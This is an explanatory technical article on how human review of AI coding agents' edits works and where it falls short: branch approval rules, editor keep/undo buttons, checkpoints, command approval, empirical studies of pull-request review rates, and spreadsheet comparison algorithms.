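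A new merge base can also make an approval stale, but GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) notes that approvals usually survive if the new base brings in no new changes. With this setting on, GitHub rejects a manual merge unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would produce, which prevents unreviewed edits at the last step.

In its paid tiers, GitLab removes approvals by default after new changes. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, it calculates an identifier from the diff after each push and compares it with the previous one. An author can therefore rebase a branch without necessarily losing approvals if the changes stay the same.

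*Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends dismissing existing approvals when new changes are pushed, because buggy or insecure code could otherwise reach the main branch without review. Reviewers then have to repeat work, especially if an agent pushes a new version after every comment. GitHub offers a compromise in which older approvals stand, but someone other than the person who made the latest push must approve that push. GitHub's documentation calls dismissal safer where unapproved additions are a concern.

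Neither rule ensures a careful second reading. GitLab keeps earlier versions of a merge request's diff, so the reviewer can save time by comparing the new version with the one she approved. By default, GitHub's branch rules also don't apply to administrators. In a small shop, the developer who assigns the agent's tasks is likely to be an administrator, so she may have to turn off that exemption before the rule can keep her from acting hastily.

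### Work that leaves no diff

Git leaves out files that match the patterns in a project's .gitignore file. Programmers use this for temporary files, passwords and settings that differ between computers. If an agent fixes a failed test by adding a missing setting to an ignored file, the test passes on that computer, but the pull request doesn't contain the setting, and the program may fail everywhere else. Running the tests in a fresh copy of the project would expose the problem. The command "git status --ignored" lists the ignored files, but not what changed in them.

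Agents can also act on systems that have no files in the project at all. An agent with access to the shop's database might run this command while investigating a complaint about prices:

```sql
UPDATE products SET price = 90 WHERE price = 100;
```

An agent may change the price of every product that cost 100 to 90, while its pull request contains only a small code fix or nothing at all. The pull request may also not show emails the agent sends, refunds it issues or settings it changes at a payment company. Reverting the pull request reverses none of these actions.

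A log of the agent's commands would show the update, and so might the database's own records, which are better evidence if the agent can't edit them. To see what the update changed, the developer can compare the products table with a backup, as long as she allows for changes other people have made since the backup.

These checks come after the prices have changed. For planned work, it is safer to have the agent put the command in a script in the pull request, so a reviewer can read it before anyone runs it. But she can't tell from the text alone whether the command affects 3 products or 3,000, so she should first run it on a copy of the database and look at the rows that change.

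## Accepting and rejecting edits inside an editor

Most AI code editors save an agent's edits to disk before the developer accepts them, just as an agent's database command can change the shop's prices before anyone has read it. The editor shows deleted lines in red and new ones in green, with buttons to keep or undo the changes.

Users don't always realize that an agent's edits can take effect before they accept them. One user of Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, rebuilt an app and found the agent's changes already live before accepting them. In the forum thread *Why does Cursor apply diffs immediately before the user accepts them?*, Cursor's team replied that edits apply immediately, "Keep" confirms them and "Undo" reverts them.

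VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, works the same way with GitHub's Copilot. As of autumn 2026, VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* states that running the program or its tests uses the pending edits, and that "Keep" only clears their pending mark. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, a tutorial from June 2026, instead states that edits are not saved until the user accepts them. The first page is newer and more detailed, so it is probably right.

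Saving first lets the shop's developer try an order of 100 on the agent's version before she decides. But if she leaves the decision until tomorrow, anything that runs from that folder uses the wrong price in the meantime.

### What the buttons cover

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files freely in its default mode but requires approval before changing one. In "acceptEdits" mode, it edits files without approval. The table compares the tools as of the dates shown.

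| Tool | As of | Saved before review? | Smallest unit to accept or revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Editor Window | May 2026 | Yes | One change |
| Cursor, Agents Window | May 2026 | Yes | One file |
| VS Code with Copilot, editor window | Autumn 2026 | Yes | One change |
| VS Code with Claude or Codex | Autumn 2026 | Yes | No "Keep" or "Undo", only diffs |
| Claude Code, default mode | 2026 | No | One edit |

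Cursor's two windows differ because the newer Agents Window is for managing several agents at once. A team reply in *When using 'Agents Window', should Approve/Undo diffs be visible and actionable* directs anyone who wants to review each change to the older Editor Window. In November 2025, Cursor described a file-by-file review in which the user rejects unwanted lines and then accepts the rest. By September 2026, Cursor's *Reviewing and testing code* instead recommended watching the diff while the agent works, asking an agent to look for problems, and dividing the work into small commits.

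Some customers dislike losing the separate buttons for each change. In *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, one complained of getting a single review button for 1,181 added and 413 deleted lines. Another wrote that the agent often gets 90% of the code right and one or two changes wrong, and that separate buttons are most useful in those cases.

The buttons also don't cover every edit. VS Code tracks only changes that the agent makes with supported editing tools. Suppose the shop's agent corrects the spelling mistakes with a terminal command:

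```bash
sed -i 's/recieve/receive/' email.py receipt.py
```

This replaces the misspelling in both files, but neither edit gets a "Keep" or "Undo" button. The developer has to look for them in the editor's Source Control view, which lists changes by comparing the files with the last version saved in Git.

Bugs can hide edits too. In February 2026, users of Cursor 2.5 reported that when an agent edited the same file several times, the editor accepted some of the edits by itself. Cursor's team confirmed the problem in *Cursor Keeps Auto-Accepting Its Own Changes* (2026) and traced it to how the editor tracked changes. A reply in *Agent edits are not showing in file preview* described a related fault, in which the editor highlighted only the first change in a file. If the agent had moved the discount function correctly and altered the condition in a second edit, the editor would not have highlighted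 the altered condition. One user also reported in *Not all Agent edits are shown in diff view* that "Undo all" left such edits in place.

Even when the accept and reject buttons work, they can move the reviewer on too soon. A Cursor user complained in *Keep/Undo change feature now hops ahead, often way too far* that each click took him to the next change, sometimes in another file, before he had finished reading the surrounding code. VS Code also moves to the next change automatically, but users can turn this off. Staying at the current change is probably better for finding defects that span several parts of the code.

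### Keeping some hunks and undoing others

In an example from VS Code's tutorial, an agent makes ten changes to a file, and nine are correct. The tutorial advises the user to keep those nine and undo the other one, which works if the nine don't depend on it.

In the discount change, they do. Its three hunks delete the old function, add the new one and update the call in checkout.py. If nothing else calls either function, the eight possible selections have these results:

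| Hunks kept | What happens at checkout |
|---|---|
| None | Works as before |
| New function | Works as before, and the new function is unused |
| New function and new call | Works, and the old function is unused |
| All three | Works |
| Deletion | Fails because the old function is gone |
| New call | Fails because the new function doesn't exist |
| Deletion and new function | Fails because checkout.py still calls the old function |
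| Deletion and new call | Fails because the new function doesn't exist |

Half the possible selections break the program. A selection works only if it includes the new function whenever it includes the new call, and the new call whenever it includes the deletion. The editor groups changed lines only by position, not by these dependencies, so changes that serve one purpose can be split across several hunks.

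A hunk can also serve more than one purpose. Suppose the developer notices ">" in discounts.py and clicks "Undo" beside it. The function is new, so all its lines are in one hunk. The editor removes the whole function, and checkout fails. She should instead keep the hunk and change ">" to ">=" by hand, or ask the agent to do it.

Some partial selections run without an error, which makes them harder to notice than a failure at checkout. Suppose an agent changes a function to return the discount as 10 instead of 0.10, and changes the checkout code to divide it by 100. If the developer undoes the first edit and keeps the second, checkout divides 0.10 by 100 and gives a discount of 0.1%. An order of 200 then costs 199.80 instead of 180.

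### What an editor would need to group hunks

An editor could prevent some of these failures by recording which hunks depend on which. If the developer undid the new function, the editor would offer to restore the old call and the old function too. If she kept the deletion of the old function, the editor would also keep the new function and the new call.

To find the rules, the editor would have to parse every changed file and match each name with its definition, including names in files the agent didn't touch. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether deleting "discount" is safe. It would still miss the change from 0.10 to 10, because both are numbers and no name changes. It could also miss a setting that refers to something by a piece of text, like the storage system in Jiang and colleagues' example.

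Testing every selection is impractical. Three hunks allow eight selections, but a typical patch in the test of RucTangle had 21 hunks, which allow more than two million (2²¹). But the editor needs to test only the selection the developer has made. If the edits are already on disk, she can do this herself by running the tests after the last "Undo". The tests will catch the missing function if any of them goes through checkout, and the tiny discount only if one checks the price.

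The untangling tools described earlier could suggest groups, but they still put many statements in the wrong group. GitHub's *Pull request “Files changed” public preview and merge experience* (November 2025) announced that Copilot would group the changes in a pull request. Mistakes matter less when groups are only for reading, because a reviewer can still read a misplaced hunk. If one click accepts or rejects a whole group, the same mistake can break the program.

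### Undoing a whole request

Returning to an earlier state that worked is often safer than undoing only some of the changes. VS Code takes a snapshot, called a checkpoint, of the affected files before it processes each request. Restoring a checkpoint returns those files to their earlier state and removes the later part of the conversation. "Undo" leaves the conversation as it was, so an agent may continue as though a rejected function still existed unless the developer tells it that the function is gone.

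Cursor also creates a checkpoint for each prompt that leads to code changes, according to a team reply from April 2026 in *Cursor 3*. In documentation from July 2025, Cursor warned that its checkpoints don't record the user's manual edits. Claude Code has a "/rewind" command that can restore the code or the conversation separately, according to a third-party summary of Anthropic's guide, *Checkpointing* (2026).

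Restoring a checkpoint undoes every change made since a request, which avoids broken selections but can also remove good work. If the developer asked for the discount change first and the spelling corrections second, going back to the state before the first request removes both. Committing the files to Git after each satisfactory step gives her more states to return to.

According to VS Code, restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments, so the altered prices in the shop's database would remain.

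### Approving a command is a separate decision

Agents often ask for permission to run a command. The developer has to decide before it runs, and she may not be able to undo it. She usually decides on a code edit after the agent has made it, and she can still change the code after accepting it.

The two decisions have separate settings. Cursor's Auto-review mode, introduced in Cursor's *3.6 · Changelog*, covers terminal commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It runs approved kinds of command immediately and others in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. For the rest, a language model decides whether to allow the action, try something else or ask the user. These checks don't establish whether an edit is correct, such as whether ">" is the right operator. Claude Code has similar modes. According to Anthropic, it requires confirmation before deleting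 certain critical folders, even if the user has set a rule that allows it.

Users can easily confuse the two. In the thread about bringing back per-change review, Cursor's team suggested turning off automatic running so that the agent asks before applying edits. But in August 2026, Cursor listed only commands, web requests and outside tools as subject to Auto-review. A developer who wants to approve edits in advance should first test the setting on an unimportant file.

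VS Code also lets a project list specific files that need confirmation before an agent's edit is saved, and the shop could include pricing.py. The rule applies only to editing tools, so a terminal command like the spelling correction could still change the file. If the developer approved that command, she would approve an edit she had never seen as a diff.

### Meta's trial of suggested patches

Showing people more AI-written code to accept or reject can slow them down. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, tested this at Meta with a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a patch. For example, if a reviewer asks for a missing check, a language model writes it and the tool shows the patch below the comment. Whoever wrote the change can then apply the patch on the review page or in an editor.

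In a randomized trial from 17 October to 21 November 2024, only one of two groups of reviews had these patches. Changes with patches spent 5.5% longer in review, including waiting time (p = 0.029). The time reviewers spent viewing the change rose by 6.7% according to the paper's table, although its text gives 5.5% for this too. Engineers said they felt they had to check the AI's patch before approving the change.

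The team then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still expand them, and left them visible to authors. In a second trial, which ran until mid-December, viewing time was 1.24% higher with patches than without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.66). Maddila and colleagues conclude that collapsing the patches solved the problem.

That is plausible, but the second trial doesn't rule out a slowdown. A p-value of 0.66 for a 1.24% increase implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4% to 7%, which just includes the increase from the first trial.

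Neither trial measured defects, so the reviewers' extra time in the first may have been wasted or may have gone into stopping bad patches. Authors applied patches for about the same share of comments in both trials (10.7% and 10.5%), so reviewers' checking didn't noticeably change how many patches authors used, though it could have changed which ones.

### What an acceptance rate measures

Companies often report the share of suggestions that users accept, which depends heavily on what counts as a suggestion. Meta's team calculated one rate from all comments that seemed to call for a code change, and another from only the patches it displayed, most of which had to pass automatic checks first. The two Llama models below are Meta's own, further trained on its code and reviews.

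| Model | Applied, per comment calling for a change | Applied, per patch displayed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, second trial | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama, smaller training set | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama, larger training set | 19.8% | 28.7% |

The first rate rose clearly with the larger training set, while the second hardly changed (p = 0.054). Someone who saw only one column could reach a different conclusion about how much the extra training helped.

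Acceptance is also hard to detect. Many of Meta's authors pasted a patch into their editor instead of clicking "Accept", so the team searched the final code for exact matches. If an author renamed a variable after pasting, the team could count the patch as discarded. The low rates therefore don't mean that the other patches were wrong.

A company that counts every edit kept in an editor as accepted will include some that nobody read. VS Code marks edits as kept when the user stages them, which means selecting them for the next Git commit. An older mode, which VS Code plans to remove in February 2027, can also keep edits automatically after a delay. In Cursor, turning off the "Inline Diffs" setting makes the editor keep every edit without showing the accept and reject buttons, according to *How to I bring back Keep ALL*. In *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view*, a user of Google's Antigravity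 editor noticed that accepting an edit seemed to have the same effect as ignoring it.

Suppose three developers receive the discount change. The first reads every line, keeps all three hunks and then changes ">" to ">=" by hand. The second clicks "Keep all" without looking. Both have an acceptance rate of 100%, but only the first developer's code calculates the right price. The third keeps two hunks, undoes the new function and retypes it with ">=". She ends up with the same code as the first developer, but her acceptance rate is 67%.

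*VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a website for studying how people program with agents. Participants ask an agent to build a web page, view the diff, try the result and accept or reject the edits. The site logs their requests, their own edits and their decisions about the agent's code.

In one study, 13 computer science students used it to make 22 browser games, averaging about 13 requests per game. Two of the researchers rated these games as more enjoyable, creative and stylish than games the agent made alone, even when the agent received seven follow-up requests based on its own ideas. Agreement between the raters was low (a kappa of 0.23), and the students may have done better because they gave better instructions, not because they reviewed the code. The main text doesn't report how often they opened or accepted diffs.

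VibeJam's buttons apply to a file or to the whole codebase, so it can't yet record decisions about single hunks. If that feature were added, researchers could have the agent introduce a mistake in some tasks by altering a condition in the code. They could then record whether participants displayed the altered line, how long it stayed on screen and whether the mistake was still there when they submitted the page.

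## How much human review agent-written code receives

Researchers have used projects' records of approvals and comments to test the suspicion that people skim agents' code and approve it.

### Approving without comment is not new

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a mid-sized software company from January 2024, before most of its developers used AI, to April 2026. Early on, people reviewed about 89% of the company's pull requests. They commented on about 39% of all pull requests and approved about 50% without a written comment, which is called a silent approval. So even then, more than half of the human reviews left no comment.

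*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public GitHub projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. In the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests, excluding those from accounts that submit huge numbers of changes automatically.

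### One company's push to double its output

A study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year with the help of AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

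| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent human approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the drop in the share of pull requests reviewed by people was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that people commented on fell by almost half, but the company had about three times as many pull requests, so people probably commented on more of them in total than before.

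The extra silent approvals don't seem to come from an increase in trivial changes. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share of pull requests with ten or fewer changed lines fell from 31% to 22%.

Reviewers also didn't treat AI-labelled changes more leniently than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, labelled pull requests were as likely as unlabelled ones to receive a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or rejection, with no more rounds of review. If people were approving code just because an AI wrote it, the labelled changes should have had fewer comments and probably shorter reviews.

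But this comparison can't show whether AI made reviews less thorough across the whole company. The labeled changes may also have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Part of the decline came from company policy, which introduced AI reviewers and, late in the period, automatic approval for some changes. This made review look faster than it was. Early on, 90% of merged pull requests with a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The same figure for all merged pull requests peaked at only 66 hours and then fell, because more of them were merged without a commented human review.

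### What reverts miss

If reviewers had let many more defects through, the company might have had to undo a larger share of its changes. But the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but reverts are a weak test of review.

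Suppose the shop's developer learns in March that orders of exactly 100 have cost too much since January. By then, other code depends on discounts.py, so instead of reverting the old pull request, she opens a new one that changes ">" to ">=". That change counts as a bug fix, not a revert. Counting reverts also misses code that works but is hard to maintain.

In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means developers seldom used AI to undo a change, or at least seldom labelled it that way. The result doesn't measure how often they had to undo a change that AI had written.

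Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than pull requests as a whole. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These authors seem to have been busier in general, rather than specifically repairing their work. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

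### Agents' and people's changes in the same projects

Duma and colleagues found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had no recorded review. The sample covered many kinds of project and included no human-written pull requests for comparison, so this figure isn't strong evidence of neglect. When the researchers looked only at projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's.

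The table divides all the pull requests in those shared projects by who reviewed them. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Recorded review | By agents (9,616) | By people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Human only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any human review** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

People therefore took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Many of these may belong to one person working with an agent, which would fit the earlier finding that the developer who assigns a task usually also merges the result.

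Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. They would count the company's silent approvals as unreviewed, so their figures can't be compared with the company's 68%. The figures are also weak evidence of how many people looked at a change.

On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading every line of the change or only a warning that a check failed. The main category of human review includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the remaining comments aren't all careful criticism either. The comparison doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes.

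### Fewer comments per line

In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the number of human comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the others. The share of pull requests that received a human review hardly changed for those without detected AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

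The average reviewer may have worked as hard as ever even though comments per line fell. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.83 times as much. If every contributor's output grew that much and reviewers wrote as many comments as before, the rate would fall to 1 ÷ 2.83, or about 35% of its old level. The researchers also counted no more than 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, which lowers the rate for very large changes. The most natural reading is that comments didn't keep up with the growth in code, so each line probably got less attention.

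The 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators are a clearer case of missing review. Each used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of such pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% later, although the decline was smaller in projects that were active throughout. Only 3% to 7% of the pull requests had a human comment on a specific line. The researchers chose the accounts by volume, not AI use, so some may have been submitting simple, repetitive updates.

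### Whether reviewers become more lenient

Skimming might also develop gradually, as people see one harmless change after another. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

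Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). But some of this link arises because GitHub records each review as an approval, a request for changes or a comment. Someone who finds less to criticize will approve more and comment less, even if she reads just as carefully. The agents also improved during 2025, so there may have been less to criticize. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time.

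They argue that reviewers did not become more lenient in general, because approvals of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This suggests a cause specific to agents, which could be growing trust, better agents, or developers giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the harder ones.

The median time from opening a pull request to a person's review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes waited longer in the queue and then got less active reading. Their data don't separate waiting from reading, so the increase doesn't show how much review the changes received.

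### What reviewers say they do

Surveys can cover code reading that leaves no record. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), by Newman, Bird and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 survey responses collected there in July and August 2026.

Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Among those who could compare reviewing before and after programmers began writing code with AI, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% said less often. Larger changes and pressure to review faster had also become more common. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

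Most respondents (71%) also said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said AI tools now deal with small problems, which leaves reviewers free to think about larger ones. Others said there was too much code to review in detail. A reviewer who concentrates on design might ask whether the shop needs a separate discounts.py and never compare the two conditions.

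Using AI to review code didn't seem to help respondents keep up. Those who used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't, perhaps because people with too many reviews are more likely to try it. Even so, 78% of those asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews.

Survey respondents reported which organizational and workflow strategies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The last column is the second figure divided by the first, which shows roughly how often people who had used or seen a strategy chose it as one of the two most helpful.

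| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Tell reviewers the intent and the decisions behind a change | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Require a change to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
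| Block very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Training and sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |

Self-review ranks first in the survey partly because many respondents had encountered it. Training ranks low overall but did best among the few who had tried it, although respondents who had seen only one or two strategies had few to choose from. Nobody measured whether any of these strategies helped reviewers catch defects. About 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and people who find review frustrating may have been more willing to respond.

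### Inattention, triage or unrecorded reading

Some skimming is almost certain, because there is too much code to read carefully. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average developer's pull requests changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would take about 63 hours, up from 26. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey, at a different company, spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or roughly 26 to 43 hours a month. Moved and generated code takes less time to read, but even at twice the speed, reading everything would take up most of those review hours.

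Skimming can still be a deliberate choice. In the same survey, 57% said they had become more selective about what they look at within a change, and 36% said they now more often adjust their attention to the risk. Such triage makes sense if reviewers can recognize the risky changes. The discount change looks safe because it is a short pull request, described as a move, with passing tests. A reviewer saving her time for riskier work would approve it as quickly as one who wasn't paying attention. None of these studies checked whether silent approvals go mostly to low-risk changes, which researchers would need to do to distinguish triage from inattention.

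Some reviewers also read more than the record shows. In the survey, 38% said they now leave out more of their minor comments, so they may be reading as much as before. An AI reviewer may already have raised the points a person would have made. The developer who assigned a task may also have read the agent's edits in her editor before the pull request existed. Unrecorded reading could account for many of the public pull requests without comments. It is a less convincing explanation for the company, where silent approvals per reviewer doubled while changes grew larger, because reviewers would have needed far more time to read them.

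Overall, the evidence suggests that overloaded reviewers are scrutinizing everyone's code less. It gives weaker support to the idea that they are especially lenient with code written by agents.

A team can check its silent approvals by asking the reviewers about a few of them. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more formal version for AI laboratories, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. They haven't tried it, but their arithmetic also applies to reviews. If a quarter of silent approvals came from people who couldn't explain the change, a random sample of 17 would include at least one such approval 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁷). For the discount change, the team would only need to ask the reviewer what an order of exactly 100 now costs.

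## Comparing spreadsheets and tables

A spreadsheet cell can contain a formula as well as the number it produces, but people normally see only the number. A reviewer of an agent's edits may need to see changes to both. An ordinary diff of the files doesn't help, because modern Excel files are compressed archives. Meerkerk (2019) points out in *Comparing Spreadsheets* that the text inside the archive is also unreliable to compare, because Excel may reorganize it when someone saves the workbook. A comparison tool therefore has to read the cells and match old cells to new ones.

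### When a new row shifts everything below it

Suppose the shop has a price list with the product in column A, its cost in column B and its price in column C. An agent inserts a desk below the lamp:

| Row | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lamp, 100, 120 | Lamp, 100, 120 |
| 3 | Chair, 50, 60 | Desk, 150, 180 |
| 4 | Table, 200, 240 | Chair, 50, 60 |
| 5 | (empty) | Table, 200, 240 |

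The simplest tool compares A2 with A2, B2 with B2 and so on. It reports nine changed cells, although the agent filled in only three. In a list of 1,000 products, it would report almost 3,000 changes for the same insertion, and a price the agent altered by mistake would be very hard to find among them.

Tools have to align the rows and columns before comparing cells, but many don't. Meerkerk tested ten tools, and only three detected inserted rows and columns. None recognized a moved block of cells.

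### SheetDiff and RowColAlign

Chambers, Erwig and Luckey (2010), in *SheetDiff*, proposed an alignment method that improves the match one step at a time. As Meerkerk describes it, SheetDiff repeats these steps:

1. Compare the two sheets cell by cell, and find the row and the column with the most differences.
2. Try four edits to the old sheet: delete that row, delete that column, insert the new sheet's version of the row, or insert its version of the column.
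3. Keep whichever edit leaves the fewest differing cells.
4. Stop when the sheets are similar enough, and list the remaining differences as changes to single cells.

In the price list, rows 3 to 5 differ in every cell. If SheetDiff picks row 3, inserting the desk row into the old sheet removes all nine differences, so SheetDiff reports one inserted row.

This method is called greedy because it always takes the edit that looks best at the moment. That edit can turn out to be wrong later. SheetDiff sometimes inserts a row and then deletes it again, and occasionally it never finishes.

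RowColAlign, a later algorithm by Harutyunyan and colleagues, looks for the best overall alignment instead. It extends the longest-common-subsequence method for lines to two dimensions, finding the largest set of rows and columns that appear in both sheets in the same order and nearly unchanged. It identifies the rows outside this set, then the columns, removes them, and compares the remaining cells in pairs. If a matched row or column still differs in most of its cells, RowColAlign reports one change to the whole row or column.

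Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the two algorithms using a planted model, in which a program made random changes to spreadsheets and recorded them. They could vary the size of the sheet, the number of possible cell values, and the chance that the program deleted a row or column or edited a cell. On the hardest tests, which used large sheets with many changes, SheetDiff had error rates of 52%, 60% and 96%, depending on the number of possible values. RowColAlign made no errors on these or on easier tests.

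The result is good evidence that RowColAlign aligns rows and columns better, but the test included only the kinds of change RowColAlign was designed for. It left out formulas, copied blocks and cells filled by dragging a formula down a column. RowColAlign is also slow on large sheets. For a sheet with *n* rows and *n* columns, its running time grows with *n*⁴, so a sheet ten times as tall and wide can take 10,000 times as long.

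Meerkerk's own tool, CompareXL, speeds up the comparison by calculating a short numerical fingerprint for each row and column and skipping those that match. He tested it on spreadsheets from the energy company Enron for which other researchers had documented corrections, and it correctly identified 29 of 31. It also finished comparing 13 of 16 pairs of very large workbooks within an hour. The number of differences seems to have caused the three failures, because CompareXL compared each of those workbooks with an identical copy in under a minute.

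### One formula copied a thousand times

Inserting a row also changes the text of formulas. The chair's price was "=B3*1.2" before the agent added the desk and "=B4*1.2" afterwards. The formula still multiplies the chair's cost by 1.2, so a reviewer doesn't need to see this change.

Excel has a second notation, called R1C1, that describes where a cell is relative to the formula. In this notation, every price in the list has the same formula:

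```text
=RC[-1]*1.2
```

A formula written with relative references can mean "multiply the cell one column to the left in this row by 1.2". Inserting a row elsewhere in the table doesn't change that formula. If the agent changes 1.2 to 1.25 in 1,000 rows, a tool that uses relative references can report one changed formula and the range of cells it applies to.

Jansen, Hermans and Tazelaar (2018), in *Detecting and Predicting Evolution in Spreadsheets*, used this notation to study workbooks at a Dutch energy network company, one of which contained about 100,000 formulas. Their algorithm, FormulaMatch, lists the unique relative formulas in each version and matches old formulas with new ones. It ranks possible matches by how few characters would have to change and by properties such as a formula's result and how many cells depend on it. It then pairs the formulas using a method Gale and Shapley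 devised for assigning students to colleges. The algorithm first pairs each new formula with the old formula it resembles most. If several new formulas are paired with the same old one, it keeps the best match and tries the others with their next-closest old formula. It counts any old formula left unmatched as deleted, and any unmatched new formula as added.

However, a list of unique formulas doesn't show how many cells use each one. If the agent replaces the lamp's formula with a plain number, the list stays the same because 999 other rows still use that relative formula. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (2009) describes a method that could avoid this problem. It divides a sheet into rectangles of cells that share a relative formula or have no formula, and compares the rectangles. Here, C2:C1001 would shrink to C3:C1001, showing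 that C2 had changed.

### A formula replaced by its own result

Replacing a formula with a number can be hard to notice because the displayed value may not change. The lamp's cost in B2 is 100, so its price formula, B2 × 1.2, shows 120. If the agent calculates all the prices in a script and writes the lamp's result back to the sheet as the constant 120, the cell still shows 120.

| Lamp's price in C2 | Before the edit | After the edit | After B2 rises to 110 |
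|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the cell | =B2*1.2 | 120 | 120 |
| Displayed value | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Correct price | 120 | 120 | 132 |

Comparing values right after the edit shows no difference, but comparing cell contents shows that the agent has replaced the formula "=B2*1.2" with the fixed value "120". If the reviewer sees only the values, the mistake stays hidden until the supplier raises the cost to 110. The shop then sells the lamp for 12 less than it should, and its markup falls from 20% to about 9%.

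People lose formulas this way too. Meerkerk cites a study in which Xu and colleagues examined 47 spreadsheet templates and 490 workbooks made from them. For 79% of the templates, users had introduced at least one error, most often a missing formula. CompareXL has a separate category for a formula that has become a value, and it counts the change under both data and formulas, so a reviewer who looks at only one of the two lists will still see it.

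Without the old version, a tool has to look for indirect signs of a change. In *Data Clone Detection and Visualization*, Hermans, Sedee and colleagues search for formula results that someone has copied elsewhere as plain values. Their method works only if the original formula is still in the spreadsheet. If the agent overwrote the only copy, the old version is much better evidence.

Checks based on values can also give agents credit for entering a constant instead of a formula. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which tests how well agents complete business spreadsheet tasks, identifies the cells whose values or formulas need to change. One of its measures is the share of those cells whose computed values match a correct file. If B2 is 100, entering 120 scores the same on this measure as entering "=B2*1.2".

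### Edited and recalculated cells

Comparing values has the opposite problem when someone changes an input. If the developer raises B2 from 100 to 110 while the formula is still in place, the lamp's price rises from 120 to 132, and the sum of the three original prices rises from 420 to 432. She has edited one cell, but the comparison shows three changes. In a large workbook, one such edit can change thousands of values.

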